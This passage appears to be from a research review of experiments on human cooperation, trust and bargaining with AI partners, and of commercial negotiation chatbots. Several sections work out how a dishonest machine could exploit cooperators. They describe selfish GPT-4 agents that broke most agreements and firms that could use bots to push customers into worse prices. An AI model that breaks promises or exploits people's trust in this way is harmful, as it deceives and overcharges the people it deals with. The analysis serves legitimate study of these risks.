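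The gap ranges from 13 points to nothing, and Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues also found none in one-shot games. Some of this variation is probably chance, because few people played in the American and Japanese samples. The machine penalty in a single prisoner's dilemma therefore seems small on average. None of these players could talk to their partner, and the penalty can disappear when players can communicate. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, found that one exchange of messages was enough to sustain cooperation with GPT-5.2.

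Part of the apparent conflict over trust comes from comparing beliefs with actions. A person can trust a machine to cooperate and still cheat it, in which case an observer sees only the lack of cooperation. But this doesn't explain why the two studies disagree about trusters, since both measured the same action. In the American experiment, people trusted the machine slightly more often than they trusted a human (78% against 74%), while in the ChatGPT experiment they trusted it clearly less often (62% against 74%).

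The most plausible reason is that people had different machines in mind. The Americans played an unnamed AI that supposedly weighed outcomes much as people do. Dvorak and colleagues' players played ChatGPT, which nearly half of them had used. Ferraz and Houf's auction experiment also found that people respond to what they hear about a machine's skill, not just to the word "AI". Making two choices side by side may also have prompted players to treat ChatGPT differently. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Bazazi and colleagues also had everybody play both kinds of partner and found little difference in cooperation.

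Who gets the money also matters. When ChatGPT trusted recipients on another participant's behalf, they returned only 8% less than when a human trusted them. In an American game where the machine played for nobody, recipients honoured its trust less than half as often as they honoured a human's. This fits the idea that a human beneficiary protects a machine from exploitation, which bargaining experiments have tested more directly. But the two games also had different payoffs, and recipients could return any amount in the ChatGPT game but had only two options in the American one. Even when the machine played for a person, neither Dvorak and colleagues nor Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues found that people treated it quite like a human.

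Of the five studies of people's choices compared here, only Dvorak and colleagues' used an LLM. The type of machine may not much affect how people behave in a single game without conversation, because they can't observe how the machine works and so respond to its description. But it greatly affects whether their trust is warranted. The American players gained by trusting the machine because the researchers had programmed it to be as honest as people are. That is no reason to expect the same honesty from an LLM, or from a machine that a company has built to make money.

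### Who can be exploited

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 100, 70, 30 and 0, a machine can exploit a person only if that person cooperates. A machine that always defects gets 100 points from a cooperator but only 30 from another defector. Against the American players, who cooperated with machines 36% of the time, it would earn 55 points on average. If they had cooperated as often as they did with humans, it would earn 64. People who defect, whether from greed or fear, avoid being exploited but give up the chance of mutual cooperation.

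The recipient in a trust game is safe too, because nobody moves afterwards, but the truster can be betrayed. A machine that always betrays trust gets 100 points from each American who trusts it, 30 more than an honest machine would, and the truster loses the 30 points they could have kept. Since 78% of trusters chose to trust, betrayal would earn the machine about 23 extra points per game on average. Reluctance to cooperate with machines didn't protect these players, because they showed it when they could profit from defecting but not when they moved first and had to decide whether to trust.

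With ChatGPT, the share of people who handed over money fell from 74% to 62%, which would reduce the number of people a dishonest machine could betray by about a sixth. The amount at risk was also smaller, because a betrayed truster lost 2 of 5 units.

Defecting is risky in Chicken, however. In that game, 44% of the Americans defected against the machine, and most people expected it to cooperate. If the machine had defected too, both it and these players would have received nothing, while the players would have earned 20 points by cooperating. But if the machine's owner convinces people in advance that it always defects, their best reply is to cooperate, which gives the machine 100 points and them 20.

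## Repeated games and conversation with a machine partner

People who play a machine repeatedly can judge it by how it plays, not just by what they were told about it. If they can also talk to it, both sides can make promises and threats, although nothing forces either side to carry them out.

Anwar and Georgalos studied both in 2026 with 234 students at two British universities, most of whom played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against GPT-5.2. The instructions told these students that their partner was an AI chatbot. The payoffs were (the person's first):

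| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Person cooperates | 30, 30 | 0, 37 |
| Person defects | 37, 0 | 17, 17 |

Each round had an 80% chance of leading to another, so a game lasted five rounds on average. Every student played seven games, each against a new partner or a fresh copy of the AI with no memory of earlier games. One game, drawn at random, paid 8p a point.

| Partner and chat | Students | Person cooperated |
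|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 54 | 49% |
| AI, one chat before the first round | 72 | 84% |
| AI, chat before every round | 54 | 85% |
| Human, chat before every round | 54 | 76% |

A single conversation raised cooperation by 35 percentage points, and further conversations added almost nothing. Without chat, between 50% and 65% of the students cooperated in the first round, compared with 85% to 93% of those who could chat every round. The AI's moves don't explain the increase, because it opened with cooperation in about 90% or more of games whether or not it could chat.

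Earlier programs had a similar effect with much simpler language. According to Anwar and Georgalos, Jacob Crandall and colleagues found in 2018 that giving a program a set of ready-made messages roughly doubled mutual cooperation, raising it to the level seen between human players.

The students cooperated 8 points more with the AI than with a human, though the difference could be chance (p = 0.051) and shrank to 3 points in the last three games. These results show no sign of a machine penalty when people can talk, but it isn't clear that talking removed one, because no group played against a human without chat.

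Another complication is that the students who chatted with the AI were at Lancaster, while those who played it without chat and those who chatted with each other were at Birmingham. A difference between campuses is unlikely to explain a gap of 35 points, but it could explain one of 8.

Trusting this AI was warranted. It rarely defected first, and it usually retaliated when the student defected. Over five rounds with a partner playing tit-for-tat, a student would earn 150 points by cooperating and 105 by always defecting.

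### Who would retaliate

To estimate how many students would retaliate after a betrayal, Anwar and Georgalos calculated which mixture of six strategies best fitted the students' choices, allowing for occasional mistakes.

Three of the strategies are new here. A grim trigger player cooperates until the partner defects, then defects for the rest of the game. A "two-round punisher" defects for two rounds after the partner defects, then cooperates again. A win-stay, lose-shift player repeats a move that earned 30 or 37 points and switches after earning 17 or 0.

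| Estimated share of students | AI, no chat | AI, one chat | AI, chat every round | Human, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| Unconditional cooperation | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
| Tit-for-tat | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
| Grim trigger | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 5% | 12% | 21% | 8% |
| Two-round punishment | 0% | 8% | 21% | 5% |

With chat every round, unconditional cooperation was the most common strategy against the AI, while tit-for-tat was the most common against a human and absent against the AI. Even so, 54% of students used one of the other three retaliating strategies against the AI, compared with 80% who used one of all four against a human.

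The evidence for the difference in tit-for-tat is strong (p = 0.001), but the difference in unconditional cooperation could be due to chance (p = 0.062). The 40% estimate also has a margin of error of more than 20 points either way.

### What a dishonest machine could earn

GPT-5.2 made little use of the students' willingness to cooperate. A machine built to exploit them could defect in every round. Over an expected five rounds, it would earn 37 × 5 = 185 points against an unconditional cooperator, compared with 30 × 5 = 150 from mutual cooperation. A tit-for-tat player would cooperate only in the first round, so the machine would earn 37 + 17 × 4 = 105.

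Constant defection would earn between 105 and 141 against the other strategies that begin with cooperation, but only 85 against a person who always defects. The table compares constant defection with tit-for-tat, the strategy that best describes how GPT-5.2 played.

| Person's strategy | Machine earns with tit-for-tat | Machine earns by always defecting | Person earns if the machine always defects |
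|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperation | 150 | 185 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 150 | 141 | 38 |
| Two-round punishment | 150 | 126 | 50 |
| Tit-for-tat | 150 | 105 | 68 |
| Grim trigger | 150 | 105 | 68 |
| Always defect | 68 | 85 | 85 |

An unconditional cooperator's exploitability is therefore 35 points a game. The person loses far more than the machine gains, dropping from 150 points to zero. At the experiment's exchange rate, the machine would make an extra £2.80 and the person would lose £12.

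A tit-for-tat player has an exploitability of zero, because no strategy earns more against them than cooperating. They still lose money to a machine that defects, but the machine loses money too. An owner who wants only profit would have no reason to build such a machine if everybody played tit-for-tat.

In practice, the machine would face a mixture of people. Weighting these payoffs by the estimated shares gives its average earnings:

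| People play as they did with | Machine always defects | Machine plays tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 103 | 117 |
| AI, one chat | 121 | 148 |
| AI, chat every round | 148 | 145 |
| Human, chat every round | 119 | 146 |

A machine that always defected would score about 26 points a game less than one that cooperated if people played as they did with a human. It would score about the same as a cooperating machine against people who chatted with the AI every round. It could do better by returning to cooperation with people who retaliate and then forgive, while continuing to defect against those who never retaliate.

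These figures depend on people sticking to their estimated strategies after a betrayal, and the experiment can't show whether they would. Unconditional cooperators can be told apart from people who retaliate only in rounds after a defection, and with chat every round, just 16% of the rounds against the AI followed one.

Most of these rounds also don't show how students respond when the AI defects unprovoked, because the student had usually defected first. Cooperation broke down in 32% of the games with chat every round, and the student was the first to defect in 95% of those. By the paper's percentages, the AI defected first in about four of the 378 games. A student who forgives the AI for retaliating may feel that they deserved it, and may be less forgiving if it defects unprovoked.

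Anwar and Georgalos warn that their estimates describe play "consistent with" a strategy, not the rule a person would follow after a betrayal. The 40% of students classed as unconditional cooperators may include many who would have stopped cooperating if the AI had cheated them. An experiment in which the AI betrays people without provocation would show how many.

### Promises and threats

In the single chat before a game, the AI committed itself to a choice 98% of the time, compared with 39% for the students. It also threatened to punish defection in 96% of these chats, compared with 11% for the students.

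Anwar and Georgalos report that participants almost always kept promises to cooperate but carried out only half of their threats. These figures combine the students' statements with the AI's. When players could chat every round, the AI made about 544 of the 558 threats, so the finding about threats almost entirely describes GPT-5.2. A student who defected after such a threat had a roughly even chance of escaping punishment in the next round.

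The promises made cooperation easier because GPT-5.2 mostly kept them. But a dishonest machine can make the same promises, and someone new to it can't tell the difference. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) tested people with machines that differed in how often they kept their promises, in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*.

In one experiment, 1,152 students in China played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each time. Players earned 70 points each if both cooperated and 40 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 80 and the cooperator got 10. Before choosing, each player sent two short messages.

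Some students played other students, and the rest played GPT-4. The researchers told GPT-4 to take on one of three personalities: the "cooperative" agent was to care about both players' payoffs, the "selfish" one only about its own, and the "fair" one about both but more about its own. They did not tell any of the agents to make or break promises.

Half of the students knew whether their partner was a human or a machine. Among them, most conversations ended in an agreement to cooperate, whatever the partner:

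| Partner | Agreed to cooperate | Partner broke the agreement | Person broke the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 76% | 45% | 45% |
| Fair agent | 88% | 10% | 57% |
| Cooperative agent | 81% | 0% | 68% |
| Selfish agent | 80% | 72% | 79% |

People cooperated about as often with fair agents as with humans, and less often with the other two types of agent. Wang and colleagues conclude that fair agents overcome the machine penalty. That conclusion may need qualifying, because people broke agreements with fair agents more often than with humans. But they also made more agreements with fair agents, so the share of all games with an agreement that the person kept was similar, at about 38% with fair agents and 41% with humans.

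The cooperative agent never broke its word, yet people cheated it more often than the fair agent. Distrust doesn't explain this, since they rated both agents as more trustworthy than humans. This is the same willingness to exploit a cooperative machine that Karpus and colleagues found in games without conversation. It was weaker among the students who knew only that their partner might be a machine, which suggests that people exploited the agent partly because they were told it was a machine.

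Wang and colleagues argue that people respond better to a machine that occasionally breaks a promise, because it resembles a human who cooperates but won't tolerate being cheated. The experiment can't establish this, because the three agents differed in both what they said and how often they broke agreements, and the researchers didn't vary promise-breaking on its own. Agents could also see how earlier rounds had gone, so their behavior may have depended partly on how people treated them.

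People's beliefs about each other may matter more than their opinions of their partner. Students earned money for correctly guessing how often other participants in their group had cooperated. The average guess was 54% among those playing fair agents, 39% for cooperative agents, 37% for humans and 22% for selfish agents. These guesses predicted a student's own cooperation better than any of their opinions of the partner did. But the students guessed after playing, so their guesses may partly reflect their own play.

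### Do people notice a dishonest machine?

The selfish agents talked people into agreements about as often as the cooperative ones did, but they gained little because people kept only 21% of these agreements. Assuming the two sides broke agreements independently, a selfish agent earned about 41 points per agreement, barely more than the 40 from mutual defection. A fair agent earned about 38 and a cooperative agent about 29.

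All these students were given the same description of their partners, "intelligent machines", so those who met selfish agents must have become more guarded because of what the agents said or did. Since each round brought a new partner, they seem to have applied what they learned from one machine to the next. This protects people if the next machine is dishonest too, but it would also make them wary of an honest one because of how the others behaved.

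*The effects of social presence on cooperative trust with algorithms* (Liefooghe, Min and Aarts, 2023) varied a machine's honesty more directly. The 101 participants played two blocks of 64 rounds of a trust game, taking turns as truster and recipient. When a participant trusted the opponent, both got 20 points if the opponent honoured that trust; otherwise the opponent got 40 and the participant got nothing.

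A program made all the opponent's choices, honouring trust 75% of the time in one block and 25% in the other. One group believed they were playing the experimenter, whom they had met on a video call. A second group knew they were playing an algorithm. A third group also knew this, but the experimenter stayed online during the game.

Participants trusted the program in 42% of rounds when it was mostly honest and in 22% when it was mostly dishonest. They adjusted their trust both when they thought the opponent was a human and when they thought it was an algorithm, and there was no sign that they adjusted less to an algorithm.

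Participants adjusted enough that the mostly dishonest program earned less from their trust than the mostly honest one did. The dishonest program averaged 35 points each time a participant trusted it, compared with 25 for the honest program. But participants trusted it about half as often, so it earned about 7.7 points from trust per round in which they could choose whether to trust, compared with 10.5 for the honest program.

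Regardless of the program's conduct, people also trusted a supposed human more often (43% of rounds) than an algorithm (23%). Trust fell during the game, and faster with the algorithm unless the experimenter was online. The points had no cash value, so participants lost no money by trusting a dishonest program or refusing to trust an honest one. People with money at stake might learn faster.

The program's dishonesty was also easy to notice, because participants saw a message after every betrayal saying that the opponent had abused their trust. A buyer who overpays a sales chatbot gets no such message, and so has much less to learn from.

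### What changes when people know it is a machine

People can also fail to notice that a machine is treating them well. *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 698 people played at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, about half with another person and half with a program. The researchers told some people the truth about their partner and told others the opposite, which separated the effect of what people were told from the effect of how their partner played.

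The program, S++, learns during the game. It rewards cooperation, sometimes forgives a lapse, and punishes prolonged defection. People cooperated in 46% of rounds with the program and 41% of rounds with a human. The difference arose mainly because cooperation between humans declined over the game, while cooperation with the program held steady.

The program did best when people thought it was human. Revealing that it was a machine cut cooperation by about 10 percentage points, which cancelled its advantage over a real person. The label had no clear effect in the first round but lowered cooperation in the second and third. People who believed they were playing a bot kept cooperating less for the rest of the 50 rounds, despite seeing how it played.

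This probably cost them money, since people who cooperated more with the bot tended to earn more. The researchers told another 190 participants that people do better if they treat the bot like a human, but they played much like participants who hadn't been told.

The bias also made the program less cooperative. S++ has a target payoff that starts at the level of mutual cooperation and falls when the program earns less than the target. As the target falls, the program becomes less likely to try for mutual cooperation. The target fell further when people knew they were playing a bot, because they defected more. People who start out doubting such a program can therefore end up with more reason to doubt it.

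*When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether labelling an LLM opponent as human or machine affects cooperation. Thirty participants each played 150 rounds against GPT-4 Turbo, which was presented as a human for 50 rounds, a rule-based AI for 50 and an LLM for 50. Participants cooperated 54% of the time with the supposed human and about 48% with each of the declared machines.

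The size of that gap is uncertain because the study had only 30 participants. The gap came mainly from the men, who cooperated 58% of the time with the supposed human, 51% with the declared LLM and 42% with the rule-based AI. Bazazi and colleagues also found that men accounted for most of the extra exploitation of bots in one-shot games.

Participants also took 14% longer to decide with the supposed human than with the declared LLM. In a questionnaire afterwards, 87% said they had rewarded or punished the LLM more than the rule-based AI. Jiang and colleagues had described the rule-based AI as following code written by programmers, so participants may have seen less point in trying to influence it. If so, people may be less likely to retaliate against a machine they think can't change its behaviour.

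Neither experiment on labels let people talk to their partner. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, everyone who played the AI knew it was one, and cooperation was 84% after a single chat. An honest machine that can talk may therefore lose little by disclosing that it is a machine, and so may a dishonest one, at least until it first breaks a promise.

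## Bargaining with machines over money and prices

A buyer can gain from a deal with a machine and still leave the machine most of the gain, as in the mattress example. An experiment can show how evenly the two sides split the gain, because the researchers know exactly how much there is to divide. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), 78 students in Osaka bargained over 100 points, either with each other or with GPT-5.4.

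### One round, step by step

In alternating-offer bargaining, the players take turns proposing a split, and delay costs both of them. In the Osaka version, the first mover makes an offer, and the second mover either accepts it or makes a counteroffer. If the first mover rejects the counteroffer, they make one last offer. If the second mover rejects that too, both get nothing.

Each stage of delay multiplies the first mover's points by 0.6 and the second mover's by 0.4. Economists call these numbers discount factors.

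| Stage | Who makes the offer | Value of a point to the first mover | Value of a point to the second mover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First mover | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Second mover | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | First mover | 0.36 | 0.16 |

If both players want only money, we can find the result by working backwards. At stage 3, the second mover would accept almost nothing, so the first mover could keep about 100 points, worth 36. At stage 2, the second mover must therefore offer 60 points, which are also worth 36 to the first mover (60 × 0.6). That leaves the second mover 40 points, worth 16. So at stage 1, the first mover can offer 16 and keep 84.

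Almost none of the students offered as little as 16, and GPT-5.4 did so only once. It offered 40 in 253 of the 260 rounds in which it moved first. A student who rejects an offer of 40 can't earn more and will almost certainly earn less, because even if the student then demanded all 100 points and the AI agreed, those points would be worth only 40.

Some students still rejected the offer. Those facing an AI whose earnings went to nobody made counteroffers asking for about 81 points, which would be worth 32 if the AI accepted. They gave up at least 8 points on average to reject a split they presumably thought unfair.

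### Who receives the machine's money

Fu and colleagues divided the students into three groups of 26. Students in one group bargained with each other. Those in another bargained with GPT-5.4, knowing that the AI's points would not affect anybody's pay. In the third group, each student had a 50% chance of being paid what an AI in the same role had earned from somebody else, so the AI's earnings could go to a person. Everybody played ten rounds, and one randomly drawn round paid 40 yen a point.

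| | Human partner | AI, nobody receives its earnings | AI, a person may receive its earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' average opening offer | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Even splits among 130 opening offers | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Students accepting an opening offer below 50 | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
| Student's average earnings as first mover | 51.4 | 56.3 | 55.7 |
| Student's average earnings as second mover | 38.0 | 36.7 | 40.2 |
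| Rounds ending without a deal | 8.5% | 1.9% | 0% |

Students offered the AI about 3.5 points less than they offered a human. Their average offer did not clearly change when a person might receive the AI's earnings, but they then rejected only 3 of the AI's 126 unequal offers, compared with 18 of 129 when nobody would receive the earnings.

That comparison is less certain than the number of offers suggests, because each student responded several times. The difference is still significant at the 5% level in an analysis that accounts for the repeated responses.

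The payment rule also halved the chance that a student's own bargaining would determine their pay, so rejecting a low offer cost them less on average. That should have led to more rejections, not fewer. Generous offers also cost less on average, but offers didn't rise.

Lower offers to the AI may reflect less concern for fairness, but they were also good business. In a separate test, Fu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 every possible opening offer 100 times. It accepted 30% of the time at 24 points, 62% at 30, 84% at 34 and 98% at 38. When it rejected an offer, it usually proposed giving the first mover 60 points, worth 36 after the delay. A student who accepted that counteroffer would earn, on average:

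| Opening offer to the AI | First mover's average earnings |
|---|---|
| 24 | 48.0 |
| 30 | 57.1 |
| 34 | 61.2 |
| 38 | 61.5 |

The students' average offer of 38 was therefore close to the best they could have made. GPT-5.4 also did not play purely to maximize its own payoff. When it rejected 30 points and asked for 40 at the next stage, it gave up 30 points for a counteroffer worth only 16.

Before playing, students predicted roughly the same opening offers from the AI as from humans, and overestimated how much the AI would offer. This mistake needn't have reduced their earnings, since accepting 40 was the best choice whatever they expected. It would matter more if a high expectation led someone to hold out for a better offer that never came.

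### What a firm could do with this

If a shop's chatbot mentioned the people it works for, such as a family that owns the business or a salesperson on commission, customers might accept prices they would otherwise refuse. This is an inference from the Osaka results. Fu and colleagues didn't test a sales message, and their AI couldn't talk about who would receive its earnings.

In the Osaka game, an AI that always offers 40 keeps 60 each time somebody accepts. It earns 51.6 points a round from these deals at an 86% acceptance rate and 58.6 at 97.6%. The true gain from the higher acceptance rate would be somewhat smaller than this 7-point difference because the AI can still reach a later agreement after a rejection.

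Accepting more offers also made the students better off in this experiment, because rejecting 40 was a poor choice. But if a customer can buy the same mattress for less elsewhere and sympathy for the seller stops them from walking away, the shop gains at the customer's expense.

The effect may be weaker in a shop. A student might feel more sympathy for another student than for a company's owners. The students also had a shared interest in accepting, since each might be paid from the points that others left to the AI. Because the students didn't open with higher offers when there was a beneficiary, telling customers about one may help a shop more when the chatbot names the price than when the customer does.

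*Ultimatum Bargaining* (Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues, 2024), an earlier experiment with the ultimatum game, suggests the same. It varied both the algorithm people faced and whether a human would benefit from the algorithm's earnings. People were more willing to forgo money when a human would benefit. They generally made little distinction between human and algorithmic opponents, or between an algorithm that imitated people and one that maximised its gains.

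### Refusing to deal with a machine

People are sometimes uncomfortable bargaining with a machine even when a human benefits from its decisions. In *For What It's Worth*, Erlei, Das and colleagues (2022) ran an ultimatum-game experiment with 480 participants. Responders could choose to face a human, a human advised by an AI, or an AI that made the decisions for a human. Most chose a human opponent, and they demanded more money to accept a deal with the AI acting alone.

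The researchers also paid participants for accurate predictions, so they could compare each responder's choice with what that person expected to earn. Most responders who expected to earn more from a human chose one, but most who expected to earn more from the autonomous AI still avoided it.

These people weren't necessarily making a mistake. They may dislike bargaining with a machine enough to give up money to avoid it, much as people may do to avoid the pain of betrayal in the trust game. But low trust in a machine's offers can't fully explain their choice, because they avoided the AI even when they expected it to pay them more.

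*Inequity Aversion Toward AI Counterparts* (Borthakur, Diep and Plaks, 2025) used a 21-round ultimatum game in which people couldn't avoid the machine but could reject its offers. They rejected offers that gave them the smaller share more often when the offers came from an AI than from a human, and reported feeling worse about the AI's offers. When an offer gave them the larger share, they were less likely to reject it if it came from an AI. People seem to have objected more to an AI taking too much than to a human doing so, and to have had fewer objections to taking too much from an AI. This resembles the willingness to exploit machines that Karpus and colleagues found in one-shot games.

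The Osaka students, by contrast, accepted unequal offers from humans and from the AI at about the same rate overall, and in the last five rounds they were more likely to accept them from the AI. They also reported less anger and disappointment with the AI than with other students. One possible reason is that GPT-5.4 almost always offered 40 points, which is only mildly unequal, and rejecting that offer meant giving up a lot. The studies differ in too many ways to settle whether people are generally harsher towards a machine's low offers.

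The evidence about the offers people make is more consistent. Both the Osaka students and the players in Dvorak and colleagues' ultimatum game offered less when an AI would respond. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (2026), which pools experiments on many kinds of artificial agents, also finds that people share less with an artificial partner than with a human.

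Refusing low offers protects people even when it costs them money. Suppose a bot is dividing £10, and 90% of people accept £4 but only 30% accept £1. The bot earns £5.40 on average by offering £4 and £2.70 by offering £1. An owner who knows this will program it to offer £4, even to customers who would have accepted £1. Anything that makes people less willing to refuse, such as sympathy for someone who benefits from the bot's earnings or a belief that the machine must be right, weakens this protection.

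### When machines get better terms

A wholesale price determines how a supplier and a retailer share the profit on each item. If an item costs £4 to make and sells for £10, a wholesale price of £7 gives each side £3. At £8, the supplier makes £4 and the retailer £2.

In *Haggling with a Bot*, Chen and Huang (2026) had people act as retailers and bargain with LLM suppliers over wholesale price and quantity. According to Fu and colleagues' summary, the deals mostly resembled those that earlier research had found between humans. The LLMs obtained higher prices and a larger share of the profit when the retailer both had to bear the cost of unsold stock and could exchange only structured offers with the supplier.

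A retailer who bears the cost of unsold stock has a harder calculation. If they buy 100 items at £7 and sell only 60 at £10, they spend £700 and take in £600. A higher wholesale price reduces the profit on items that sell and increases the loss on those that don't. An LLM may handle this calculation better than a person, or people may argue more effectively when they can use their own words. The summary doesn't separate these explanations. In either case, the machine's advantage depended on the bargaining rules, which a firm deploying a bot can usually choose.

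A machine can also gain because customers think it is well informed. *Bargaining with algorithms* (Shen and Jin, 2024) found, in five studies covering shops, business suppliers and private sellers, that people adjusted the price less in their counteroffers when an algorithm had proposed it, because they thought the algorithm calculated precisely and knew the market.

Suppose a shop asks £900 for an item. A customer would counter with £800 if a human had set the price, but £850 if an algorithm had. If the two sides meet halfway, the customer pays £850 when bargaining with the human and £875 with the algorithm. The shop earns £25 more by using the algorithm, even if the algorithm makes no better argument and no false statement.

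The customer's reasoning confuses trust in an algorithm's accuracy with trust in its offer. An algorithm may estimate the market price very accurately and still quote a higher one, because its owner wants a profit. Good information also makes it better at estimating how much a customer will pay, so customers have reason to be more cautious of a competent algorithm when it works for the seller.

The effect was stronger among people from lower socioeconomic backgrounds, who can least afford to overpay. It shrank when the researchers cast doubt on whether AI is always right. But the studies used negotiation scenarios, and people may bargain harder when spending their own money.

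Customers may also resist a bad offer less when it comes from an AI agent, and they give the agent less credit for a good one, according to *Bad News?* (Garvey, Kim and Duhachek, 2022). A firm could exploit this by having a bot announce a price rise and a human announce a discount. However, Borthakur and colleagues find that people reject an AI's unfair offers more often. One possible reason for the difference is that a shopper who sees a high price may just think a machine calculated it, while a player who receives the smaller share of a fixed sum can see who took the rest.

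People can also turn an algorithm's rules to their own advantage. Porat (2024), in *Bargaining with Algorithms*, studied software that sets a personal price based on what each customer bought before. Buying early at a high price shows that the customer is willing to pay it. According to a review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new research, participants passed up early purchases to get better prices later, and did so more when the researchers explained how the algorithm worked.

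This suggests that disclosure is more useful if it includes the machine's pricing rule, not just that it is a machine. According to the review, people probably wouldn't be as patient with Uber, Amazon or an airline. A shopper who needs a flight tomorrow can't wait several rounds to train the software.

### People and machines in the same trading game

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared how well people and machines bargain by giving the same trading game to 216 people, two LLMs (GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro), and a specially written program.

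Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everybody. Each player privately learns what the other colours are worth to them, between 10 cents and $1 a chip. If a blue chip is worth 20 cents to one player and 90 cents to another, the first can sell it to the second for a green chip. The seller then gains 30 cents and the buyer gains 40.

Each player proposes three trades, and the other two decide whether to accept. If both accept, one of them is picked at random to make the trade. The human players received their gains from one of their two games in cash.

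The special program used Bayesian reasoning to revise its estimates of the other players' values after each decision. For example, if a player refused to give up a blue chip for a green one, the program concluded that blue was worth at least 50 cents to that player. It then proposed the trade with the highest expected gain for itself.

Qian and colleagues compared each group's total gains with the most that the group could have gained if somebody who knew all the values had arranged the trades:

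| Players | Share of the possible gains | Typical proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian programs | 74–80% | Asked for more chips than they offered; often rejected |
| People | 59% in the three-colour game | About as many chips offered as requested |
| GPT-4o | 62% in the three-colour game | Often offered more chips than they requested; usually accepted |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42–45% | Also generous, but with smaller total gains |

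GPT-4o and the human players gained about the same in total but traded differently. The LLMs sometimes proposed trades that would have lost them money, offering up to five chips for one. People tended to offer one chip for one, and many said fairness was part of their strategy.

Each group contained only people, only GPT-4o players or only copies of the Bayesian program, so the experiment can't show which kind of player would win against the others. The percentages measure what each group gained as a whole. If one Bayesian program got better terms, another in its group got worse ones, so a high percentage shows that the group found good trades but doesn't show that its members could exploit a human.

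The program also assumed that others would accept any trade that left them better off, which was true of its copies. People may refuse such a trade because it looks unfair, so the program might earn less from them. GPT-4o might instead give away too much, since a greedy human could simply accept its most generous proposals. Qian and colleagues warn that more demanding opponents could exploit this generosity, but they didn't test whether they would. Both LLMs date from 2024, so newer models may bargain differently.

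People's habit of trading chips one for one may also be exploitable, because swapping equal numbers of chips can benefit one side much more than the other. If a person values red chips at 50 cents and blue chips at 55 cents, swapping a red chip for a blue one gains them 5 cents, while the other side might gain 80 cents. A machine that had worked out these values could propose trades that look even and keep most of the gain.

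### Negotiation bots in business

Walmart has over 100,000 suppliers, and about a fifth of them had signed standard terms, often without negotiating, according to Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (2022). Hiring enough people to bargain with these suppliers would have cost more than it saved, so Walmart used a chatbot from Pactum AI.

Walmart invited about 100 suppliers to a pilot in which a chatbot negotiated with them, and 89 agreed to take part. The chatbot reached a deal with 64% of them, above the target of 20%, in an average of 11 days. ProcureCon Supply Chain, a trade conference, also reports that Walmart saved an average of 1.5% on the spending it negotiated and got more time to pay.

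A supplier that previously received $100,000 would receive $98,500 after such a saving. If the supplier borrows at 8% a year, waiting an extra month for the money costs it about another $660. But Walmart could offer some suppliers more business in return for a discount, so a supplier might accept a lower price and still be better off. It is unclear from the average saving how many were.

Michael DeWitt, who co-wrote the article reporting these results, was a vice president at Walmart International, according to *Understanding Walmart's Automated Supplier Negotiations*. His position gave him access to figures that outsiders couldn't get, but also a reason to concentrate on what Walmart gained.

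Pactum's own figures are more favourable. PYMNTS's *Walmart Reportedly Finds 75% of Vendors Prefer Negotiating With Chatbot* quotes a company press release reporting a 68% deal rate, a 3% average saving, and 83% of suppliers finding the chatbot easy to use. About three quarters reportedly preferred it to a human negotiator.

Suppliers may have good reasons for that preference. ASCM's *AI Powers Procurement at Walmart* reports that suppliers liked being able to make counteroffers easily and consider Walmart's offers at their own pace. But a supplier can enjoy the process and still get a worse price. The chatbot works within exact limits on what Walmart will concede, and the supplier doesn't know those limits. Suppliers who disliked the idea may also have declined to take part, which would inflate the satisfaction figures.

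Less is known about bots that bargain with shoppers. Nibble has negotiated prices at the fashion retailer ASOS and at mattress shops, and on the Chinese second-hand marketplace Xianyu, an LLM agent bargains with buyers for the seller. Fu and colleagues cite both as examples of AI bargaining in real markets but give no results for either. A seller on Xianyu may be an ordinary person selling used belongings, so buyers may feel more sympathy for the seller than they would for a large retailer.

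To tell whether a bot made customers worse off, researchers need to know what the same customers would have paid without it. Walmart's suppliers had often not negotiated before, so the savings don't show whether a human buyer would have treated them better or worse than the chatbot did. With Nibble, a discount from the listed price isn't necessarily a gain for the shopper, because a shop that expects people to haggle can raise the listed price first. If it used to charge £860 and now asks £940, a shopper who bargains the price down to £870 pays £10 more than before.

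Companies that use chatbots to haggle with customers have the records to compare negotiated prices with fixed ones, but little reason to publish the results. A shop could randomly offer some visitors a fixed price and let others negotiate with the chatbot, then compare what each group paid and how many left without buying. The two groups could pay the same on average even if trusting customers paid more with the chatbot and experienced hagglers paid less, so the shop would also have to report how widely prices varied and who paid the most.

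## Programs that extort cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

A machine that defects in every round profits only from people who keep cooperating, because people who respond to how it plays soon defect too. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) describes rules that profit from people who do respond. Such a rule rewards cooperation often enough that a person earns the most by cooperating in every round, but it also defects often enough to keep most of the gain.

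### How the rule works

The payoffs are the usual ones: 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for a lone defector whose partner gets 0. The program below, which two research teams have tested on people, defects in the first round. After that it looks only at the previous round:

| Previous round | Chance that the program cooperates next |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 9/13 (69%) |
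| Only the program cooperated | 0 |
| Only the person cooperated | 7/13 (54%) |
| Both defected | 0 |

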